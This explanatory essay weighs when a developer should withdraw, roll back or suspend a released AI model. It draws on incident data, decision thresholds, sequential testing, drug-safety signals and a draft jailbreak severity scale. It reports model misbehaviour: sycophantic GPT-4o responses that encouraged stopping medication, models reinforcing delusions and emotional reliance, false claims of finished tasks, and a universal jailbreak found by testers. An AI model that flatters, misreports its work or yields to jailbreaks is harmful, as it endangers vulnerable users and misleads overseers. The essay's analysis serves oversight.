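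The testers used just over a dozen accounts, too few to estimate a failure rate. But if properly linked accounts produced no timely alerts, an investigation is justified, and OpenAI's average of 15 minutes a day doesn't address that concern. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long alerts take on real accounts.

Incident databases collect cases from many developers, which helps people spot recurring faults. They are much less useful for comparing models, because a model with ten times as many reported incidents may be more dangerous or may just have ten times as many users.

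Lawsuits can reveal what happened in a single person's conversations over months. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. It also mentions reports of at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting after extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but cautions that these associations do not prove the chatbot caused them. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have died by suicide anyway. But a transcript in which a model encourages suicide is evidence of a serious fault even if nobody can prove that it caused the death.

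Evidence from courts also comes late. In February 2026, the month OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that a California court had recently coordinated a number of the cases into one proceeding. OpenAI added that first filings often omit relevant facts, which may be true, though OpenAI is the defendant.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis?

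OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) has the best-known figures from live use. The company estimated what percentage of users and messages showed possible signs of three problems. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so even tiny percentages meant many people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
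|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added these up to nearly three million people. The real total is lower because some people showed more than one sign. The two suicide percentages also measure slightly different things, since OpenAI counted only explicit signs in the percentage of users but included implicit ones in the percentage of messages.

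To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, checked them with outside clinicians and used automated detection to find matching conversations. It called the results initial and warned that small changes in method could alter them considerably. False alarms are a particular problem. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 signals a crisis, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. In a million messages, it would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Counting every flagged message as a crisis would give a rate about eleven times the true one.

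The figures also describe the state of the users, not harm done by the model. Any large population includes some people in crisis, and OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people who did not use ChatGPT. The rate could stay at 0.15% even if the model was harming users, and it could rise because more people in distress were turning to ChatGPT for help.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about mental health, 65% in those about self-harm and 80% in those about emotional reliance, compared with the version of 15 August. But it did not say how common such responses had been, so readers cannot use these percentages to work out how many remained. The standards also involve judgement, and clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

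OpenAI has not updated the user percentages in its later posts. The February 2026 post gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users, and the May post reported only internal tests. The closest thing to an update is a study by Williams and colleagues, who measured the model's own failures in about 700,000 conversations with the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026. They found that, per 100,000 responses, 5.2 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, 3.7 gave unsafe help with self-harm, and 32.1 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance.

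These rates are more useful for deciding whether to reverse a release, because they measure what the model did. Even the lowest would mean 37,000 failures in a billion responses. For GPT-5.2 the rates had been 3.5, 5.1 and 12.6, so unsafe help with self-harm had become less common, while encouragement of emotional reliance had more than doubled. The simulation had predicted that such encouragement would fall slightly, to 10.6. Some of the change may reflect differences in who was using ChatGPT and for what. Even so, a rise this large in a serious category is worth investigating, and tests before release had not revealed it.

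### What outsiders cannot see

Researchers outside a company normally can't see users' conversations with its model. They can show that the model sometimes fails, but not how often it fails in real use or whether a fault has become more common since an update. They also can't see the model's full reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was a mistake or deliberate deception.

Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested WildChat, a public substitute for private data that contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in private data. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were on average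 within about a factor of three of the real rates. That is surprisingly accurate for such old data, but too imprecise to detect a doubling in a failure rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most relevant to agents, such as false claims to have finished a task.

Sheahan and Carroll therefore want developers and researchers to build newer public datasets, with users' consent, that include long conversations and tool use. Developers would check these datasets against their private records so that outsiders would know how far to trust the results. The datasets would probably still underrepresent people in crisis and would certainly underrepresent criminals, because neither group has much reason to volunteer its conversations.

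Developers could also publish more aggregate statistics. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* already gives the share of messages that involve multimedia in each of 126 countries, so the company can evidently classify and count messages without exposing anyone's conversations. It could publish each model's failure rates in the same way. For misuse, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers, policymakers and standard-setting bodies share information about threats, which would help one company recognise an attack that another had already seen.

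Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish a model's predicted failure rates in its system card and report the real rates after release. This would especially help with rollback decisions, because a developer could not redefine success after seeing the results. Outsiders would know when a model did worse than its developer predicted, and by how much. They would still depend on the developer's grader, so an independent auditor would need to check a sample of the grader's judgements against the conversations.

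## How does withdrawing a model differ from withholding it?

Suppose a developer learns that a model may be seriously harmful. If the developer withholds the model before release, people lose only the good it might have done. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, for example, no one lost a model they were already using. Withdrawing a released model also disrupts the work of the people who use it, and comes too late to prevent some of the harm. The same evidence can therefore justify withholding a model but not withdrawing it.

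### The threshold before release

Let q be the probability that a new model is seriously harmful. If it isn't, releasing it brings a benefit B. If it is, releasing it does net harm H. B and H are totals for everyone affected, measured in the same units, and H covers only marginal risk.

Releasing the model is worth (1 − q)B − qH on average, and withholding it is worth zero. The developer should withhold the model when (1 − q)B is less than qH. Adding qB to both sides turns this into B < q(B + H), so the rule is:

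Withhold when q > B / (B + H).

If the benefit is 10 and the harm is 190, the threshold is a 5% chance that the model is harmful (10/200), so the model must be at least 19 times as likely to be fine as to be harmful.

Nobody can measure B and H this precisely, but the formula helps people find out what they disagree about. Two people may both put the probability of harm at 3% and still disagree about the release, because one thinks the harm would be 190 and the other thinks it would be 1,000, which lowers the second person's threshold to about 1%. More testing would not settle their argument unless it showed how bad the harm would be.

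### The threshold after release

After release, the developer should count only what it can still change. Let B' be the benefit still to come if the model is not seriously harmful, H' the harm that withdrawal would still prevent if it is, and S the switching cost, the loss that removal causes to the model's users and its developer. Keeping the model is worth (1 − q)B' − qH'. Withdrawing it is worth −S, because the switching cost arises whether or not the model was harmful. Withdrawal is better when −S is greater than (1 − q)B' − qH', which rearranges to q(B' + H') > B' + S. The rule is now:

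Withdraw when q > (B' + S) / (B' + H').

| Situation | Benefit | Avoidable harm | Switching cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 10 | 190 | 0 | 5% |
| After release, with users who rely on the model | 10 | 190 | 8 | 9% |
| The same, when it is too late to prevent some of the harm | 10 | 90 | 8 | 18% |
| The same, when a good earlier version can replace the model | 1 | 90 | 1 | 2% |

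The switching cost raises the threshold from 5% to 9%. If a model has a 7% chance of being seriously harmful, the developer should have withheld it but should not withdraw it now, because withdrawing it would cause greater losses than it is likely to prevent.

The threshold doubles again, to 18%, if withdrawal can prevent only 90 of the harm, perhaps because attackers already have the answers they wanted. The developer may owe compensation for the harm it can no longer prevent, but it would owe this whether or not it withdrew the model.

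Delay can weaken the case for withdrawing a model. Suppose the probability of harm is 15% and withdrawal could still prevent the full 190. Keeping the model is worth −20 and withdrawing it −8, so the developer should withdraw it. If the developer waits until only 90 is avoidable, keeping the model is worth −5 and withdrawing it still −8. Keeping it is now the better choice, but only because the harm that withdrawal would have prevented may already have happened. A high threshold late in a model's life therefore doesn't excuse earlier delay. Once the avoidable harm falls below the switching cost, withdrawal is not worthwhile even if the developer is certain that the model is harmful.

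The last row of the table describes a rollback. Users who get the previous version back lose only what the new one added and have little to adjust to. If the earlier version lacks the fault, a 2% chance of serious harm is enough to justify going back to it. OpenAI was in roughly this position with the flattering GPT-4o update. The amount of evidence a developer needs therefore depends heavily on what it can offer users in place of the withdrawn model.

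All these thresholds assume that the developer counts everyone's gains and losses. If it counts the full benefit and switching cost but only a tenth of the harm, because other people suffer the rest, its threshold in the third row rises from 18% to about 95%. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) analyze the extreme case in *Regulation with Experimentation*. They find that a firm that earns the same profit whether or not its product is harmful, and faces no regulation or liability, introduces the product at once and never withdraws it.

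### When the chance to reverse justifies a limited release

So far the developer has chosen between full release and no release. Now suppose the probability of serious harm is 10%, twice the original threshold. Full release has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 190, or −10, so the developer should not release the model to everyone. But it could first try the model on 1% of use, using a check that catches 90% of harmful models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

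The trial is worth −0.1, which is 1% of the value of full release. The developer releases the model fully only if the trial raises no alarm. The probability that the model is harmless and passes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, for an average benefit of 8.1. The probability that it is harmful and passes is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for an average harm of 1.9. The difference is 6.2, and since 99% of use is still to come, the whole plan is worth about +6. A clean trial lowers the probability of harm from 10% to about 1%, and an alarm raises it to 50%, so the developer has good reason to act on either result. The switching cost hardly matters because few people depend on the model yet.

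The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the trial catches enough harmful models. With these figures, the plan loses its value if the trial catches fewer than about 58% of them. The second is that harm grows with use. All of the harm might instead occur at first exposure, for example if an early user copied a dangerous capability and passed it on. A trial of a bad model would then do as much harm as a full release, the plan would be worth about −11, and withholding would be better. The trial is worthwhile as long as less than about 36% of the total harm would occur during it.

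Economists developed this reasoning for decisions about nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys an environment, and Claude Henry published similar work the same year. If people will later learn how valuable the environment is, by building now they lose the chance to use that knowledge. This loss is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. For an AI model, quasi-option value is a reason to delay steps the developer can't reverse, such as publishing the weights. It is a much weaker reason to delay a small hosted trial that the developer can end.

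The argument for delay also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If people learn only by going ahead, they learn nothing by waiting.

The same disagreement has returned over AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analyse an economy whose sectors can each adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors may be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed students' learning. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, and that if the damage from a disaster would be large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly,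 partly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. But their formula multiplies the expected loss by the chance that a sector cannot switch back, so if every sector could switch back, each should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one.

They also assume that society learns about harm at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) instead assumes that harm shows up only in use. If adoption is reversible, someone who expects an initial loss may still do best to adopt, learn, and stop if harm appears. Suppose there are two equally important periods, each with the benefit of 10 and harm of 190 used above, and that full use in the first period reveals any harm. Releasing is worth 10 − 200q in the first period and 10(1 − q) in the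 second, because a harmful model will have been withdrawn by then. The total is positive if q is below about 9.5%, compared with a threshold of 5% for a single period.

Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, an optimist may have reason to hold back, while a pessimist may still accept a small amount of adoption to learn. If adoption is reversible, a small trial is never best. Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm is proportional to use, so a trial on 1% of use would detect only 1% of harmful models, whereas the example above assumes that such a trial would detect 90%.

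Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the fault. Flattery like GPT-4o's is common enough to show up in a small trial, if the developer looks for it. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear about once a week in a 1% trial of a service with a billion weekly conversations, and someone would still have to notice it. Users gain nothing from finding a fault that the developer could have found in its own tests.

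### Why entry and exit thresholds differ

The switching cost is one reason to have a higher threshold for withdrawal, and uncertainty can raise that threshold further. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered a firm that pays one cost to enter a market and another to leave, while the price of its product moves at random. The firm should enter only when the price more than covers running costs and interest on the cost of entry. Once in, it should stay until the price is so low that its loss exceeds the interest on the cost of leaving. Between these two prices, the firm should stay where it is, whether in the market or out of it. Dixit called this dependence on the past hysteresis, and found that it was significant even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

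A firm may keep operating at a loss because it could later regret leaving. Dixit's *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) notes that real firms do this for long periods. A developer might similarly wait to withdraw a model after a first bad report, because the next report may be reassuring and customers who leave may not return.

The comparison with AI models has two weaknesses. A price can keep moving up and down forever, but a model that the developer doesn't change is usually either seriously harmful or not, so the evidence should eventually settle and there is less reason to wait for a recovery. Also, Dixit's firm bears the losses from its own waiting, while a developer's waiting may harm other people. Uncertainty doesn't always favor staying in the market, either. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, found that a firm may do best to abandon a research project with an unpredictable outcome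 sooner than a simple comparison of costs and returns would suggest.

Henry and colleagues analyze a case closer to the release of an AI model. A planner pays to test a product, decides whether to introduce it, and keeps learning about it while it is on the market. The planner should introduce the product only if the probability of harm is low, but withdraw it only if that probability reaches a higher threshold. With invented numbers, the planner might introduce a product at 3% and withdraw it at 10%. At 6%, it would keep a product that was already on sale but go on testing one that was not.

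This gap appears even though the analysis assumes that withdrawal is free. The planner can gather evidence without exposing the public before a product is introduced, but afterwards it can learn only by leaving the product on sale, because withdrawal is final. So a product that only breaks even is worth keeping for a while, since it may prove safe and the planner can withdraw it if it does not.

An AI developer can also suspend the model and test it offline. Suppose the probability of harm is 12%, with a remaining benefit of 10, avoidable harm of 90 and a switching cost of 8. Keeping the model is worth −2 and withdrawing it −8. If a short suspension costs 1 and allows a review as accurate as the trial described earlier, suspending the model is worth about +4, provided the developer restores it when it passes and withdraws it when it fails. The developer therefore should not keep a doubtful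 model running just to gather evidence it could get offline. Suspension is less useful for harms that appear only in public use, and a long suspension can cost as much as a withdrawal because customers leave.

### Should the standard be the same before and after?

Some people would hold a model to the same standard throughout its life and withdraw it if they would not release it today. A person harmed by a model is no better off because the developer learned of the danger only after release. The standard also guards against gradual drift, in which no single incident seems to justify withdrawal, though together the incidents would have prevented release. And outsiders can check a single standard more easily than one where the bar for withdrawal rises with the losses the developer says its customers would suffer.

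However, asking "Would we release it today?" ignores the harm done by removing the model. At a 7% probability of harm, and before any of the harm has occurred, keeping the model in the example is worth −4 and withdrawing it −8. A developer that withdrew the model because it would not release it today would make people worse off on average. Supporters of a single standard can instead ask "Would we release it today, if people would lose 8 without it?", which leads to the withdrawal formula. The view is persuasive in this form. The developer should apply the same rule before and after release, choosing whatever does the most good on balance, and should change the threshold only if the facts change.

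Others think that users' reliance on a model itself justifies a higher bar for withdrawing it. Customers who build on a model do so at the developer's invitation, and they may have turned down alternatives that are no longer available. Someone who loses the model halfway through a project may not be able to make other plans, whereas someone who never had it can. Some users also become attached to a particular model, as many did to GPT-4o. It may sometimes even be best to promise not to reconsider an approval. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses activities whose effects appear only once they are under way and which are costly to undo, and works out when a regulator should commit not to re-evaluate them. Such a promise would encourage businesses to invest in a product, but it would be reckless for an AI model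 that might prove catastrophic.

The strength of the argument from reliance depends on who is harmed. Users who accept a risk to themselves in exchange for a useful tool have a much stronger claim to keep it than users whose tool puts strangers at risk, such as people whose hospital is attacked with the model's help. Adding up gains and losses doesn't reflect this difference, so anyone who thinks it matters should give harm to strangers extra weight in H'.

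A higher bar for withdrawing models with many users also gives developers a bad incentive. A developer with doubts about a release can protect it from withdrawal by signing up customers quickly. A strict withdrawal standard can have the opposite effect. Henry and colleagues found that a company facing compulsory withdrawal has a reason to collect more favorable evidence before introducing a product, because it then expects to keep the product on the market longer.

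Switching costs are also easy to exaggerate, because developers retire their models anyway. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after introducing it. If a model has six months left, its users will have to switch by then anyway, so the developer should count only the added cost of switching early and in a hurry as S. This cost can still be large for a hospital that gets a day's notice, but for many users it will be a fraction of the total cost of switching.

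There is also an argument for setting a lower bar for withdrawing a model than for withholding one. Before release, the victims are hypothetical, and the developer can honestly say that it did not expect to hurt anyone. If it keeps the model available after seeing the harm, it is causing harm knowingly, which most people judge more severely than taking a reasonable risk. The developer also has a special responsibility for the harm because it created the danger and only it can switch the model off. Competitors may have caught up since the release, which would reduce the benefit of keeping the model available.

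Part of this argument counts the same evidence twice. Observed harm should raise q, sometimes almost to 100%, and that alone may be enough to cross the existing threshold. Lowering the threshold because of the same incidents would be a mistake. People may also react more strongly to a named victim than to small benefits for many users. A loss of benefit to competitors is a good reason for a lower threshold, but the formula already includes it in B'.

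The point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks harm done knowingly is worse than an equal harm risked in good faith can multiply H' by some weight. In the example with an 18% threshold, a weight of 2 lowers the threshold to 9.5%. To bring it back to the original 5%, the developer would have to count harm it knowingly allows as nearly four times as important as harm it risked at release. That view is defensible for death or abuse, but hard to defend for factual errors or an irritating tone.

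A low bar for withdrawal could also discourage developers from looking for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) examines firms that can investigate a product's harms early, but only by doing less to develop it, and regulators who can act only once the product is on sale. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine, so the firm doesn't investigate. The analysis concerns products that a firm cannot easily modify, whereas AI developers can often patch a model instead of withdrawing it. But a developer that expects any confirmed harm to force a withdrawal has a similar reason not to study its own logs closely. A lower bar works better if someone other than the developer can examine the evidence.

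### Real costs and attachment to the status quo

All three arguments depend on how much people would really lose if a model disappeared, and people tend to overvalue what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It describes an experiment in which people chose how to invest an inheritance. An investment became much more popular when the researchers told people they already held it. The researchers also said the taxes and fees for changing it were insignificant, so switching costs can't easily explain the result.

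Bostrom and Ord also cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep what they had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Some households may have adapted to the service they had, which would be a real reason to keep it. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the results of any single study could have other explanations, but they note that further experiments have ruled out many of these, including transaction costs.

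Two related biases can widen the gap between withholding and withdrawal beyond what the formulas justify. People give more weight to losses than to gains they never received, so a withdrawn model seems worse than a withheld one even if the same people go without it. They also tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to a smaller harm caused by action. Because inaction means withholding the model before release but leaving it available after release, this bias can make a developer too cautious about releasing a model and too slow to withdraw it afterwards.

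Bostrom and Ord allow that people may grow fond of what they have, in which case their distress at losing it is a real consequence of taking it away rather than an error. A developer should therefore count the distress of people who lose a model they were attached to. But the developer can misjudge how strong that distress will be, and psychologists have found that people overestimate how long emotional reactions last.

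Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test to detect the bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. A developer might claim that both tightening and loosening its filter on biology questions would do more harm than good. If it chose the current setting before release and has learned a great deal since, that setting would still be the best only by coincidence. The developer can answer that changing the setting would itself be disruptive, or that the possible loss is large and the possible gain small. Bostrom and Ord accept both as legitimate replies. Their test is less conclusive for very large changes, so it suits decisions about filters and usage limits better than decisions about complete withdrawal.

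For withdrawal, a developer can adapt their second test, which imagines that an outside event has already changed the status quo. Suppose a fire at a data centre takes the model offline for a month, and its users move to other tools. Would the developer turn it back on? Assume, as before, a 12% probability of harm, a remaining benefit of 10 and avoidable harm of 90. Because users have already borne the switching cost, the threshold is 10%, so the developer should leave the model off. If it still wants to keep the model running today, only a switching cost of at least 2 can justify that. Rewriting customers' code or interrupting a clinic's treatment could easily amount to that much. If the developer can't identify costs of this size, it is probably keeping the model because it is already there.

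Anthropic decided to restore Fable 5 after 19 days offline. By then, many customers had presumably found substitutes and done much of the work of switching, so the decision was more like releasing a new model than deciding whether to keep one running.

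## How strong must the evidence be?

To apply the withdrawal threshold, a developer has to estimate from logs, complaints and tests how likely its model is to be seriously harmful. It has to decide whether an apparent effect is real or due to chance, whether the model caused it, and whether it is bad enough to act on.

Evidence that a change is real doesn't show that the model caused it or that it matters. Suppose a chatbot's logs show more conversations about suicide in May than in April. If the logs cover millions of conversations, the rise may well be real, but it might be due to students having exams in May rather than to the model. A new version of the model may also really use more exclamation marks, but that hardly matters.

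With enough data, almost any difference between two versions of a model will pass a statistical test. If a developer has a million conversations from each version, a rise in some behaviour from 1% to 1.05% is very unlikely to be chance, but it may be too small to matter or may reflect a change in who was using the model. A developer that acts on every statistically significant difference will therefore roll back many harmless releases.

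Demanding proof on all three questions causes the opposite problem. Suppose a developer investigates them one after another, and each investigation takes two weeks and gives the right answer for 80% of harmful models. Users are exposed for six weeks, and the developer withdraws only about half of the harmful models (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update within days. To answer all three questions first, it would have had to measure how often the model flattered people, test each change in the update separately, and then follow users for months to see whether flattery hurt them. A rollback also provides evidence about cause, because if the fault disappears when the old version returns, the update was probably responsible.

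### Checking the data as they arrive

After a release, conversations keep coming in, and the developer wants to stop early if things are going badly. Testing the data repeatedly as it arrives is called sequential testing, and ordinary significance tests are poorly suited to it. A test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate when nothing is wrong, but only if the developer checks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the developer checks every day and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks and about 32% with fifty, and it approaches 100% as the developer keeps checking.

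The mathematician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to test munitions without using more than necessary. His rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the model is bad divided by the probability of the same data if the model is acceptable. The developer updates the ratio after every conversation. If it reaches an upper limit, the developer stops the release. If it falls to a lower limit, the developer clears the model, and otherwise monitoring continues.

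Suppose the developer would accept harmful responses in 1 in 10,000 conversations but considers 3 in 10,000 bad. It will tolerate a 5% chance of stopping an acceptable model and a 10% chance of clearing a bad one. Wald's limits are then:

Stop the release when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18.

Clear the model when the ratio falls to 0.10 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105.

The upper limit of 18 follows from the error rates. Any run of data that raises the ratio that far is at least 18 times as likely with a bad model as with an acceptable one. The developer wants such runs to occur for 90% of bad models, so they can occur for at most 90%/18, or 5%, of acceptable ones. This holds however often the developer checks the data.

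Each harmful conversation multiplies the ratio by 3, because it is three times as likely with a bad model. Each harmless one multiplies it by 0.9997/0.9999, or about 0.9998, so 10,000 harmless conversations multiply it by about 0.135. If the first 10,000 conversations include four harmful ones, the ratio is 81 × 0.135, or about 11, and the developer keeps watching. With five, the ratio is 243 × 0.135, or about 33, which is past the limit, so the developer stops the release. Three harmful conversations in the first 2,000 are also enough to stop it. If there are no harmful conversations, the developer can clear the model after about 11,300.

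On average, the test takes about 18,000 conversations if the model is bad and 22,000 if it is acceptable. A service with a billion conversations a week gets that many in under 15 seconds, so the developer rarely has to wait for data on common faults. Recognising a harmful conversation is harder than collecting the data. An automated grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 would make the developer stop every model it tests, so people need to check the flagged conversations before the developer counts them. The test also assumes that cases are independent, so the ratio overstates the evidence from five harmful conversations with the same user, or from five people trying a prompt they saw online.

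### Why counting cases fails for catastrophes

Now suppose the acceptable rate is 1 in a billion and the bad rate 3 in a billion, and each case gives someone working instructions for a weapon. The arithmetic is the same, so the developer would stop the release after five cases in the first billion conversations, by which time there might have been five disasters. Lowering the limit would help a little, but the developer would still have to wait for the first case, because the ratio rises only when harm occurs.

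For this kind of harm, a developer must act on evidence of what the model could do, such as a test in which it completes an attack. Developers already do this before release. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how members' safety frameworks set capability thresholds. A model that crosses one needs extra safeguards if it could enable serious harm without them.

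However, capability is only part of risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A test of hacking skill identifies the hazard but provides only part of the information needed to estimate how often it will occur. A model that can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) may do little harm if few criminals use the model or if their targets have good defences.

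How much these gaps matter depends on the size of the possible harm. If withdrawing the model would harm users by 8 units, its remaining benefit is 10 units and the avoidable harm is 10,000 units, the developer should withdraw it once the probability of harm exceeds about 0.2%. Requiring conventional statistical proof makes no sense here. But even a rumour can push the probability above a threshold this low, so the developer needs a quick way to sort serious reports from weak ones. It should try to reproduce the reported attack within hours and, if it can't rule out the danger in that time, suspend the model while it investigates.

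### What medicine does with weak signals

Drug regulators often have to judge harm from incomplete reports. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but many go unreported, and the regulator may not know how many people took the drug. It therefore can't calculate how often the side effect occurs. The proportional reporting ratio gets around this by comparing reports with other reports:

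Proportional reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction / share of all other drugs' reports that mention it.

Suppose 5% of reports about a new drug mention liver damage (20 of 400), compared with 1% of reports about other drugs (1,000 of 100,000). The ratio is 5. Safety monitors commonly look for a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers are from what we would expect by chance, and here it is about 63. The new drug easily meets all three cut-offs, so the monitors would call this a signal.

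A signal leads to an investigation rather than a withdrawal because it is weak evidence that the drug caused the reaction. News coverage can prompt many reports about one drug. Patients may have had the problem before taking the drug, as when people on antidepressants report suicidal thoughts. Regulators also check so many pairs of drugs and reactions that some will pass the cut-offs by chance. A low ratio doesn't rule out a problem either, since many reports of one side effect reduce the share that mention any other.

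The regulator next reads the individual cases to check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug and ended when they stopped. It also looks for medical records that show how many people took the drug. Many investigations end with a new warning or a limit on who should take the drug.

Outside researchers could use the same ratio for AI models, since they can collect complaints but cannot see how many conversations each model has had. They might find that the share of complaints about a chatbot encouraging delusions is three times as high for one chatbot as for others. That would justify asking the developer to check its logs, but not asking it to withdraw the model.

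A developer can investigate a signal of harm much faster than a drug regulator can. It can send the same prompts to the old and new versions in an afternoon, or randomly assign users to one or the other. It therefore has less excuse for leaving a signal unresolved for months, unless the suspected harm takes months to appear.

### Absolute or marginal risk?

People who agree on what a model does may still disagree about what to compare it with. The developer can count all the harm people could do with the model (an absolute standard) or only the harm it adds to what they could do without it (a marginal standard).

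The argument for using marginal risk is that withdrawing a model protects nobody if attackers can switch to another that is just as good. Honest users, including people who defend computer systems, still lose access to it. An absolute standard would also penalize a model for providing harmful information that people could find with a search engine.

The argument against judging each model by its marginal risk is that small marginal risks can add up to a large total risk. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful to a hacker. Removing one would achieve nothing, so each company can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, but removing all five might prevent many attacks. Risk can also increase over successive releases. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best existing model, and developers allow increases of up to two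 points, ten releases will raise the chance by ten points without anyone breaking the rule.

The comparison can also change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports an Anthropic test in which models tried to develop exploits for Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, succeeded in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so an independent check would be useful. But if the result is right, a model with the skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April now poses much less marginal risk, even though the world has become more dangerous.

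Developers have not agreed on a baseline for judging a model. A developer could compare its model with tools that don't use AI, with rival models or with its own previous one, and the choice can change the decision. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline "an open question" that may benefit from a common approach across the industry.

Marginal risk is the better standard when a single developer decides whether to withdraw a model, because it measures what the withdrawal would achieve. Absolute risk matters more to governments, and to developers acting together, because they can change what else is available. It would help if developers also reported risk against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2025, to make a series of small increases visible.

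Rival products are a much weaker excuse when users are not looking for the harm. Someone whom GPT-4o encouraged to stop taking a medicine had probably not searched for a chatbot that would do so. Without the update, that person would have been talking to the earlier version of GPT-4o, so that is the right comparison.

### How bad is a jailbreak?

If any jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, few models would stay on the market, so developers need a way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

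When Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that Fable 5 would return the next day, it noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It had started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a fuller version in July. The draft's first two criteria concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how quickly the jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

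| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
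| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Under the draft, the assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor cannot lower the calculated level but can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or if no fix will be available soon.

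The scale measures marginal risk. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would receive a high rating. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating can also rise without any change to the model. If a researcher posts a secret jailbreak online, its discoverability score goes from lowest to highest, so developers need to rate jailbreaks again when circumstances change.

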